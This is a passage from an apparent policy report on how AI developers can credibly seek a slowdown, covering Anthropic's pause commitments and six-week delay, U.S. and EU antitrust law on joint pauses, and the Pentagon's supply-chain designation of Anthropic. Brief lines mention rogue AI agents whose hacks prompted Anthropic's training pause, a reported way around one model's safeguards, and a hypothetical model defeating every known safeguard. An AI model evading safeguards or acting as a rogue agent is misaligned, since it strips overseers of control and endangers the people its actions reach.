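Amodei has also answered the charge directly. In August he wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Kahn reports that many of the rules Anthropic has favored exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, and that others apply only to the most advanced models. In a statement the previous October, Amodei made a similar point about a state law that applied only to the largest companies, and said it would make no sense for Anthropic to damage the startups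 that buy its models.

By November he had answered Erickson's point about liability too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that AI regulation should not weaken existing liability and that complying with it should not shield a company from lawsuits. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he also wanted states to be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. A company trying to lock in a mild national rule would normally ask for the opposite on both points. These positions might be dropped in negotiations over a bill, but they are evidence against the simplest version of the capture theory.

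The charge is stronger for open models. Anthropic sells access to its models but keeps their weights secret, while companies such as Meta have let anyone download theirs. Regulators with the power to reverse a release could easily use it on Anthropic, but it would be almost useless against copies already on people's computers, so they might forbid open releases altogether. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models. But The AI Daily Brief noted that Anthropic did not sign a July letter in which most large technology companies urged the administration to protect open-source AI.

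Kahn also defended regulation on different grounds, which do not depend on Anthropic's motives. Restaurant chains can comply with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants can, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. By this reasoning, even a rule that helps Anthropic somewhat could be worth having. The comparison is imperfect, since opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and few companies can afford to compete in AI even without regulation.

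### Witnesses with less to gain

Officials can consider warnings from a developer's current and former employees, not just its chief executive. Coxon quit Anthropic and criticized both it and OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic did not have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Employees who own shares would benefit if new rules protected their companies, but they gain nothing obvious from telling the public that those companies are unprepared.

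Scientists outside the companies have said similar things for years. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. That month, he and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

In the earlier signaling example, officials put the chance of high danger at 0.2 and would act only if it reached 1/3. Suppose an independent scientist is twice as likely to warn when the danger is high as when it is low. One such warning raises the officials' estimate to exactly 1/3, and a second raises it to 1/2.

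The second warning adds that much only if the two scientists reached their views separately. Erickson's complaint about funding has some force here, because people who share donors, colleagues and reading lists may repeat one another's mistakes. But shared funding does not prove that anyone planned a campaign. An investor who feared AI in 2021 might well have given money both to safety groups and to a company founded by people with the same fear.

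Albergotti, a journalist who has covered technology companies for many years, concluded in 2025 that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking". That is one reporter's impression, but Karpf reached the same view of Amodei while attacking his proposals. Critics who have looked closely at the company tend to think its leaders believe what they say, but doubt they will act on those beliefs when they conflict with the business.

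### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Officials could reasonably ask what happened to Anthropic's last promise to stop. The company's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training, whatever its rivals did, if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. No other leading developer had promised a unilateral pause so prominently.

Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, in the third version of the policy. The company now commits to delaying development only if it believes it is leading the race and that the risk of a catastrophe is significant. The delay can end when Anthropic has a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or when it no longer has a lead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

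The new policy fits the company's stated view of the race, and keeping a promise that its leaders thought pointless would not have been more honest. It also fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a leader may gain from a brief slowdown but not from one that continues after its rival has caught up. But the change made Anthropic's later promises less credible. The company committed itself in 2023, dropped the commitment when competition made it a disadvantage, and faced only criticism for doing so. Given that history, Karpf reasonably expected Anthropic to revise whatever got in its way.

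In November Amodei made a narrower promise, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He didn't say what evidence would convince him of that, so outsiders can't tell whether the company is close to that point. A contract that made Anthropic forfeit several billion dollars for breaking a specific promise would be easier to trust.

### The argument for stopping alone

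Some people who worry about AI want a leading developer to take the much more drastic step of closing, and to announce that it does not know how to make its product safe and will not build something that could kill everyone. Supporters accept that this probably would not produce a global agreement, but they think it would still achieve more than asking for rules while racing to build AI, because officials have never seen a company of this size give up its main product over a danger that has not yet materialized.

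The argument for halting is that several developers have said they would slow down if others did, and one company's halt would test those statements. The company could spend its remaining money on safety research, much of which can be done with existing models. Being replaced by a less careful rival might also matter less than Anthropic thinks. The rival would want to keep control of its AI too, so it would succeed if control turns out to be easy, and Anthropic would fail as well if control turns out to be extremely hard.

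Between those extremes, the outcome could depend on how careful developers are. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, used rough numbers to explain why Anthropic continues. If AI development has an 80 percent chance of going well with Anthropic in the lead and only 60 percent with someone else, stopping alone looks like a mistake unless it changes what governments do.

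The commenter puts the chance of a good outcome at 80 percent with Anthropic in the lead and 60 percent without it. Suppose an industry-wide slowdown would raise the chance to 95 percent. If Anthropic stops and this causes a slowdown with probability *q*, the chance of a good outcome is 0.60 + 0.35*q*. This exceeds 0.80 only if *q* is above 57 percent, which seems far too optimistic. But if Anthropic's lead adds only 5 percentage points, making the chance 65 percent with Anthropic in front, *q* needs to exceed only 14 percent. The disagreement about shutting down is therefore largely about how much safer the world is with Anthropic in the lead, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that. If governments might impose a slowdown even without a halt, the required *q* is higher in both cases.

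A three-month pause would risk less than closing. The developer would stop improving its models, move its researchers to safety work, let outsiders verify the pause and ask its rivals to do the same. It would keep its staff and customers, and competitors could gain only three months on it. But officials would have less reason to believe the company, because it would be giving up much less than if it closed.

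### Objections to a unilateral halt

Officials might take a shutdown as a sign of failure. A company that was behind its rivals or short of money would look as if it had found a noble excuse for giving up, and people who already think AI is a financial bubble would say the bubble had burst. Even supporters of a shutdown doubt that anyone would take much notice unless the company were OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic can better answer the suspicion of failure now that investors have paid $81.3 billion for its shares. But skeptics could cite *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026), which called the company nowhere near profitable, although Karpf had mentioned two consecutive profitable quarters.

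If Anthropic closed, rivals would also hire its staff. Its researchers could be working for OpenAI or Meta within weeks and would take their knowledge with them. Other companies would use the chips too. Elon Musk's company, which rents data centers to Anthropic, could use them to train its own models. Some researchers would refuse to join another frontier developer, but a shutdown might still speed up the remaining companies. Pausing work while keeping staff on full pay would avoid most of this problem.

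The third objection is that the company would lose its influence. The White House invites Anthropic to its meetings because Anthropic builds some of the most capable models, and if it stopped, it would have only old ones within a year or two. But people can also gain an audience by leaving. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months at most, and his resignation post drew 165 million views, according to The Patriot Post. That attention may fade, though, whereas a company still building frontier models has new test results to show officials every few months.

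To convince officials, a halt also needs a reason that outsiders can check. If a company stops because of general unease and resumes three months later with nothing solved, officials will probably take its next warning less seriously. When Anthropic withheld Mythos, software engineers could confirm the flaws the model had found. A halt over loss of control would need similar evidence, such as an experiment in which a model repeatedly defeats every known safeguard while outside experts watch. The evidence would be more convincing if those experts found the same behavior in rivals' models.

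Shareholders might also object to a halt. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its stated mission against profits, which gives them some protection in court. But since the share sale in November, a halt would also hurt members of the public who bought shares. That makes a halt less likely, though officials would find one more convincing.

### What the developers have given up so far

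OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026. OpenAI stopped parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and Kahn reported in mid-August that some of its largest runs were still on hold. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own.

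These interruptions were real, but they were poor signals because both companies had security problems to fix. Anthropic also revealed its pause only at the start of September, about a month after reporting the incidents, so the pause could not have influenced officials before then.

OpenAI's decision not to sell shares in 2026 is equally hard to interpret. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, quote Altman as calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" and saying he was happy to do the necessary safety work as a private company. But according to Geo News' *OpenAI shelves public listing amid increasing warnings* (2026), he also said that OpenAI felt no pressure to go public. If so, it gave up little by waiting. A sale that autumn would also have meant answering investors' questions about the break-in while a senator was investigating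 it. The postponement left OpenAI free to train and release models as before.

Anthropic did not postpone its own sale. Its prospectus warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but an insincere company could have written the same warning, because companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

The outside evaluators whom Amodei promised in September to embed at Anthropic are more informative, and some had started work by late November. The money involved is small for a company of this size. The larger risk is in letting outsiders see how the company trains its models and whether it keeps its promises, and a company with something to hide would have the most to lose.

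Karpf doubted that the evaluators would stay independent. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earned far less than the Anthropic staff they worked beside, he expected them to apply for jobs at the company. If they earned as much, he thought the money would probably come from Anthropic's own backers. He compared the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop fraud at its client Enron. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but they have legal authority, while Anthropic can send its evaluators away. A law requiring such access, as Amodei proposes, would prevent that but wouldn't resolve Karpf's concerns about pay.

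### The six-week delay

Amodei announced Anthropic's biggest sacrifice on November 30. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

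The delay looks smaller when measured in money. Anthropic kept selling its existing models, so it lost only the extra income the next one would have brought in during those weeks. If that model would add $20 billion a year to sales, a six-week delay would cost about $2.3 billion, or 0.15 percent of the company's value when its shares began trading.

A cynical company might pay that for a favorable law. If such a law would make Anthropic 1 percent more valuable, a gain of $15 billion, the delay would be worthwhile only if it raised the law's chance of passing by more than about 15 percentage points. One delay is unlikely to move Congress that much, which is slight evidence that the company is sincere. But the $20 billion and the 1 percent are guesses, and officials would have to guess at them too.

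Restraint can also bring in money, which makes it harder to measure how much a developer is sacrificing. Amodei wrote in the same essay that many recruits, and sometimes customers, chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices. Its annualized sales rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by August, even though the government forced it to withdraw its best models in June. Amodei wants competitors to find that safety is profitable, but if it is, caution is weaker evidence of sincerity.

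Outsiders also could not easily check whether the delay was real. On LessWrong, one reader suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false claim would be a serious breach of trust and that an employee would probably expose it. The embedded evaluators could show whether the delay was real if they were free to publish what they saw. A third reader was uneasy that the delay would end just as the new Congress arrived.

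Anthropic took two smaller steps at the same time. According to one of the LessWrong comments, it moved a significant number of researchers from improving its models to making them safe. Lotz reports that it also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model for research on more capable successors. Older models remain available for that research, so the wait may slow it only slightly. But the wait limits what a company does with a model internally, which the government's pre-release reviews do not.

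Mowshowitz's judgment of Anthropic's wider record seems fair. He wrote that the company sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders cannot easily see.

### How officials responded

| Step in 2026 | What the company gave up | Government response by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Weeks of work, but both had security problems to fix | Responses to the break-ins, none clearly to the pauses |
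| OpenAI's postponed share sale | Money it did not urgently need | None visible |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Some secrecy | An accord with voluntary outside audits |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Perhaps a few billion dollars | None visible, but only days had passed |

Only the evaluators plausibly affected policy, and the accord was much weaker than what Anthropic had asked for. The six-week delay partly met Sacks's dare, because Anthropic had slowed down without an antitrust exemption or an approval process. But it did not convince him, and within days he repeated his accusation of regulatory capture.

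Sacks's reaction is less surprising given what he and other officials had said in September. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the United States could not pause because China would not, and that nothing else would matter if China got ahead. A larger sacrifice might convince Sacks that Anthropic was sincere but not that it was right, and it would not answer Bessent's objection.

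Members of the new Congress may be easier to persuade, but they will need evidence. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the November delay. That made the decision look principled, but it also left Anthropic with no new evidence of danger to show Congress.

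## What does antitrust law allow a developer to do?

Six days after Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object only to competitors settling the pace among themselves, not to a company slowing its own work or to companies asking the government for rules or even an exemption from antitrust law. American courts make roughly the same distinction, which gives a developer a legal reason to ask the government for a slowdown instead of arranging one with its rivals.

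### Why a joint pause is riskier than a unilateral one

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. All three require at least two parties, so a developer that decides alone to stop training does not violate it. Section 2, which deals with monopolies, can apply to a single firm, but a company that holds back its own product helps its rivals rather than excluding them.

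Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds, including price fixing and limits on output, as illegal per se. Once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement exists, the court does not ask why the companies made it. Felstead points out that a joint promise to stop developing and releasing models is, in form, a limit on output. If a court agreed, the developers could lose without presenting their evidence that AI is dangerous.

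The per se rule has exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on output because teams cannot compete without agreeing on some rules. The Court still struck down the limit. AI developers would struggle to use this exception, since each can build models without the others' cooperation.

The rule of reason might not protect a joint pause either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to compete on price for a project. It argued that low bids would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense without deciding whether the claim was true. It held that Congress had chosen competition, so a court could consider an agreement's effects on competition but not an argument that competition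 itself was harmful. A developer that defended a joint pause by saying that racing is dangerous would be making the same kind of argument.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so AI differs mainly in scale. Developers would do better to argue that a shared safety test benefits competition by making customers more willing to buy AI. That argument supports common tests much more than stopping work.

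Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, and each defendant can be liable for the whole amount. Suppose 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a six-month joint pause made their subscriptions worth 10 percent less. Each subscriber has lost $12, for a total of $240 million, so the defendants owe $720 million. At its August rate of sales, Anthropic took in $720 million about every four days. But business customers could claim far more. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges over per se violations, and the prison terms of up to ten years may worry executives more than the damages.

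### The coordinated pausing scheme

Alaga and Schuett's 2023 proposal is the most detailed plan for a joint pause. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and any similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
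5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett thought might need to be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Felstead assessed how the legal risk changes across the four versions of the scheme.

| Version | What obliges a developer to pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Nothing binding | Little, because each company decides for itself |
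| Agreement among developers | A contract with penalties | High, because it could be illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each developer's own contract with the auditor | More defensible, but one company's failed test still halts its rivals' work |
| Legal duty | A statute or regulation | Mostly gone, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

They differ most on the shared auditor. Alaga and Schuett preferred it to the other private arrangements and hoped that separate contracts with a third party would avoid antitrust trouble, though they said they were not antitrust experts. But in 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Apple had organized a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers, even though each publisher had its own contract with Apple. A plaintiff could likewise argue that no developer would have signed with the auditor unless its rivals had signed too.

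Felstead also found that the same features that would make a pause work would help a plaintiff prove an agreement. Developers need firm commitments, notice of one another's failed tests, a way to check compliance and penalties for cheating. A vague understanding would be harder to attack in court but easier to break.

A court would have some reason for suspicion. Alaga and Schuett noted that if developers used several auditors, a company that was behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists other ways for developers to work together, such as testing one another's models and sharing accident reports. These carry less legal risk because nobody has to hold back a product, though companies could still violate antitrust law by exchanging commercial secrets.

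### When asking the government is protected

The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and the Supreme Court has interpreted the Sherman Act to avoid infringing it. The resulting doctrine is called petitioning immunity, or Noerr-Pennington after the first two cases.

In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking companies. They disguised some of the publicity as the work of independent groups and helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the railroads. It reasoned that officials need to hear what people want, and that the Sherman Act regulates business rather than politics. The railroads' wish to destroy their competitors did not make the campaign illegal, and the Court found their deception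 unethical but not an antitrust violation.

*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended the protection to requests to the executive branch. A small coal company alleged that large ones and the miners' union had persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for workers at companies selling coal to a federal agency, to drive small producers out of that market. The Court held that a joint effort to influence officials does not violate antitrust law even if its purpose is to eliminate competition. So asking for rules is legal under antitrust law even if David Sacks is right that Anthropic wants them to hurt its rivals.

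The protection for lobbying does not cover private deals made at the same time. The plaintiff in *Pennington* also alleged that the union had promised the large companies that it would impose the same wages on the small ones, and the Court refused to exempt that promise. It added that a trial judge could admit evidence of lobbying to show the purpose of other conduct. If two AI developers asked Congress for a training limit and secretly agreed to observe it in the meantime, the protection would cover their request but not their agreement.

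A joint halt meant to pressure officials would also be unprotected. In 1983, about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended people too poor to hire a lawyer, refused new cases until the city raised their pay. The city gave in within two weeks. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se, even though its target was a government and its supporters thought better pay would improve the defense of the poor. Several developers that stopped training together until Congress acted would be in a similar position, but one developer that stopped by itself would not.

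The immunity also excludes sham petitions. In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), large trucking companies had allegedly opposed nearly every application by smaller rivals for operating rights, whatever its merits, more to cause expense and delay than to win. The Court let the smaller companies sue.

*Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993) made the exception narrower. Film studios had sued a hotel that rented videodiscs to its guests, and the hotel replied that the copyright suit was a sham. The Court set out a two-part test:

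- The lawsuit must be objectively baseless, so that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win.
- Only then does the court consider motive, and ask whether the company wanted to harm a competitor through the process itself instead of its result.

The studios had lost their copyright case, but it was reasonable enough to pass the first part of the test, so their motive was irrelevant. For the same reason, the exception poses little risk to a developer that sincerely wants a slowdown, or to a cynical one with a plausible case. A developer would be at risk if it filed a series of baseless safety complaints about rivals' models just to delay their reviews. Amazon's report on Fable 5, by contrast, described a real way around the safeguards, so a court would be unlikely to call it a sham even if Amazon had hoped to hurt a competitor.

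Companies that act through a private body can be liable under antitrust law, as *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) shows. A fire-safety association published a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopted almost automatically. Makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The proposal failed, 394 to 390. The steel companies argued that influencing the code was a way of influencing governments. The Supreme Court still held them liable for the code's effect on the market, because the association was not a government and some of its members had a financial interest in the outcome.

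That ruling matters for plans to make an industry body the regulator of AI. Alaga and Schuett suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, could require its members to join the pausing scheme. A company shut out by that scheme, or by the industry body that Hassabis proposed, could sue unless a government had taken control of the scheme or body.

### Warnings and joint letters

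A developer's safest option is to issue a warning alone. This involves no agreement, and a developer that also publishes a bill it would like Congress to pass, as Anthropic did in June, is plainly petitioning. Under *Noerr*, even a misleading political campaign doesn't break antitrust law, but the Court said in *California Motor Transport* that false statements to a court or an agency deciding a case may lose protection. False test results given to officials reviewing a developer's model therefore might not be protected. Other laws also apply. Anthropic, for example, now has public shareholders who could sue over misleading statements.

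A joint letter to Congress is also protected, even if every company that signs it would profit from the rule. But opponents can still try to use the letter as evidence that the companies coordinated in ways that aren't protected. The subscribers' lawsuit cites July's "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which mentioned intense pressure on companies not to slow down alone, as an early sign of coordination. Companies can reduce this risk by limiting their joint drafting to what they want the government to do, and leaving out what each company plans to do before the government decides.

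### A public offer to pause if rivals do

Anthropic said in June that it expected to pause if its rivals did. In ordinary language, that was an offer, and its legal effect depends partly on whether anyone accepts it.

Rivals can accept an invitation to act together without signing anything or meeting in private. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter demanding restrictions on cheaper cinemas, and listed all eight as recipients. The distributors went along with the main demands. The Supreme Court allowed the trial judge to infer a conspiracy, because each distributor knew that the others had received the same invitation and that the plan would work only if they all took part.

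An offer that nobody accepts isn't a Section 1 agreement, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat it as an unfair method of competition. In 2004 Valassis, one of two main American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, used a conference call with investors to try to end a price war. Its chief executive described the prices it would charge and said Valassis would cut prices again if its competitor kept going after its customers. The FTC called this an invitation to collude, which it could do without showing that the competitor had accepted. Valassis settled in 2006.

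Anthropic's June statement was much vaguer than Valassis's. Anthropic named no product, date or length of time, and was arguing to governments and the public about a danger. Valassis told its competitor what to expect, in more detail than investors needed. The June statement was therefore unlikely to lead to an FTC case.

The events of September gave plaintiffs more evidence. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the subscribers treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. The subscribers have no leaked documents or secret witnesses. Their best evidence may be that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed three days after the essay that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

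The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's caution. He had written that some coordination would need the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin giving the public confidence in its safety work. The plaintiffs say Amodei's statement shows that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's shows that they went ahead anyway. If courts accept this reasoning, companies will have a reason not to ask publicly whether their cooperation is legal.

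The complaint has a serious weakness under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), which requires plaintiffs to describe facts that make an agreement plausible. Similar behavior by competitors is not enough, and the replies to Amodei's essay set no speed limit or release date. The plaintiffs would also have to show that some product improved more slowly as a result. Anthropic's delay in pretraining, announced in November, might help them show this, but Anthropic could answer that it delayed for its own reasons and without waiting for anyone.

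A developer is much safer under antitrust law saying "we will support a law that makes us and OpenAI pause" than "we will pause if OpenAI does," because it is then petitioning the government rather than addressing a competitor. Such a law would also bind its rivals more firmly than their promises would.

### A voluntary accord at the White House

The September accord was an agreement among competitors, since five AI developers signed it. It was not a petition to the government, because the companies promised to act themselves. Its legality therefore depends on what they promised. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes only controls and audits, which do not limit what a company can train or sell. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to such promises and uphold them.

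An accord that limited the speed of AI development would be far riskier, and the president's signature would not remove the risk. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had bought surplus gasoline to support its price and argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged the program. The Supreme Court held that officials' approval gave the companies no immunity because they had not used the procedure Congress had set out for granting it. Trump's Justice Department would be unlikely to sue over an accord he had signed. But customers have four years to sue for damages, so a pause agreed in late 2026 could still bring lawsuits under the next president.

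The government can avoid much of this antitrust risk by dealing with developers one at a time. When officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's answer did not depend on a promise by Anthropic or Google, so there was no agreement between competitors that someone could challenge in court.

### Legal shelters for a joint pause

Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that policymakers already have the tools to reassure developers. These tools vary greatly in how much they protect developers.

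| Shelter | What it does | Who could still sue over a joint pause |
|---|---|---|
| A statute requiring the pause | Makes the pause a legal duty | Nobody with a good case, if the companies do only what it requires |
| A Defense Production Act voluntary agreement | Gives companies a defense in federal and state antitrust cases | Anyone who can show that they went beyond the agreement |
| A Justice Department business review letter | States whether the department intends to sue | The FTC, states and customers, and the department if it changes its mind |
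| New guidelines on cooperation | Explain how the department and the FTC judge it | The same parties, because guidelines do not bind courts |

Under the Defense Production Act, the president can invite competitors to make a voluntary agreement if conditions may directly threaten national defense. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. A president who believed that runaway AI threatened the country could try to use it to arrange a pause in AI development. But it is untested for that purpose, and an administration that sees fast AI development as a defense priority is unlikely to make the necessary finding.

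Business review letters are quicker to obtain. A company describes a plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it intends to challenge it. ProMarket notes that the department expedited several of these letters during the pandemic for companies that wanted to speed up the supply of protective equipment and medicine. Developers should expect a harder review, because they would be asking permission to produce less, at least for a while, whereas those companies were cooperating to produce more.

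The fourth shelter does not exist yet. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. On February 23, 2026, they asked for comments on new ones, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026). The institute, which generally opposes regulation, wanted explicit safe harbors for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center, which also favors free markets, asked for more certainty about safety testing and standards. The International Center for Law & Economics cited a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released, perhaps because of antitrust concerns.

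Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, agreed that replacing the guidelines was "key to promoting certainty", according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), he said he wanted America to be a giant in AI but did not want companies breaking the rules on collaboration. New guidelines from officials with those priorities would be more likely to protect joint testing than a joint slowdown. Felstead wants the new guidelines to explain when courts and agencies should judge a pause by the rule of reason.

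### European competition law

Legal protection in the United States would not cover developers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and mentions those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the others. The carmakers had not fixed prices, so the case shows that the Commission will punish companies for agreeing to hold back a technology.

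Article 101 exempts an agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A temporary pause with published safety results might qualify, but the companies would have to prove it. European courts also excuse companies if the law required what they did and left them no choice, so a binding rule is the safest protection in Europe too.

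### Should AI companies get an exemption?

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. This is a much larger request than Amodei's narrow waiver for safety conversations. The administration called it "moat-digging," implying that the companies wanted protection from competition. Senator Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give the most powerful companies in history an exemption that could let them collude. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

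For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts from across the political spectrum whether competitors that slow down for safety need special protection. The experts had no obvious quarrel with the companies, but almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption. Many did want guidance or fast answers to requests for review letters. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that technology would soon make a statute obsolete, and said agencies could revise or withdraw guidance more easily. A third preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the developers had already shown that their incentives did not lead them to protect the public.

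Felstead, who thinks a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available, also opposes a general exemption. He favors a narrow one with conditions that keep companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. The best argument for it is that Congress might permit a pause sooner than it could agree on the details of a compulsory one. But the exemption would not oblige any developer to join a pause or stay in it.

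## How could the attempt backfire?

Once a developer asks for a slowdown, officials, rivals and voters decide what happens next. Some of their responses could leave the developer or the public worse off than if the developer had kept quiet.

### Punishing the company that spoke

A government that resents a company's public statements can hurt that company and leave its competitors alone. The closest example is Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, which began with a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." The company gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.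 It thought surveillance law had not anticipated AI and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei refused publicly two days later. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

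The formal designation followed in early March. Congress wrote the law for cases where an adversary might sabotage a national security system. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the designation could restrict only work done directly under Pentagon contracts.

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures in March and ruled in August that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design. Bloomberg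 Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the judges had stressed how unpredictable AI models are at the hearing in May.

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes a serious argument for the Pentagon's side, that a supplier able to withhold or alter vital technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. But Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

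Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the request was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company says the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

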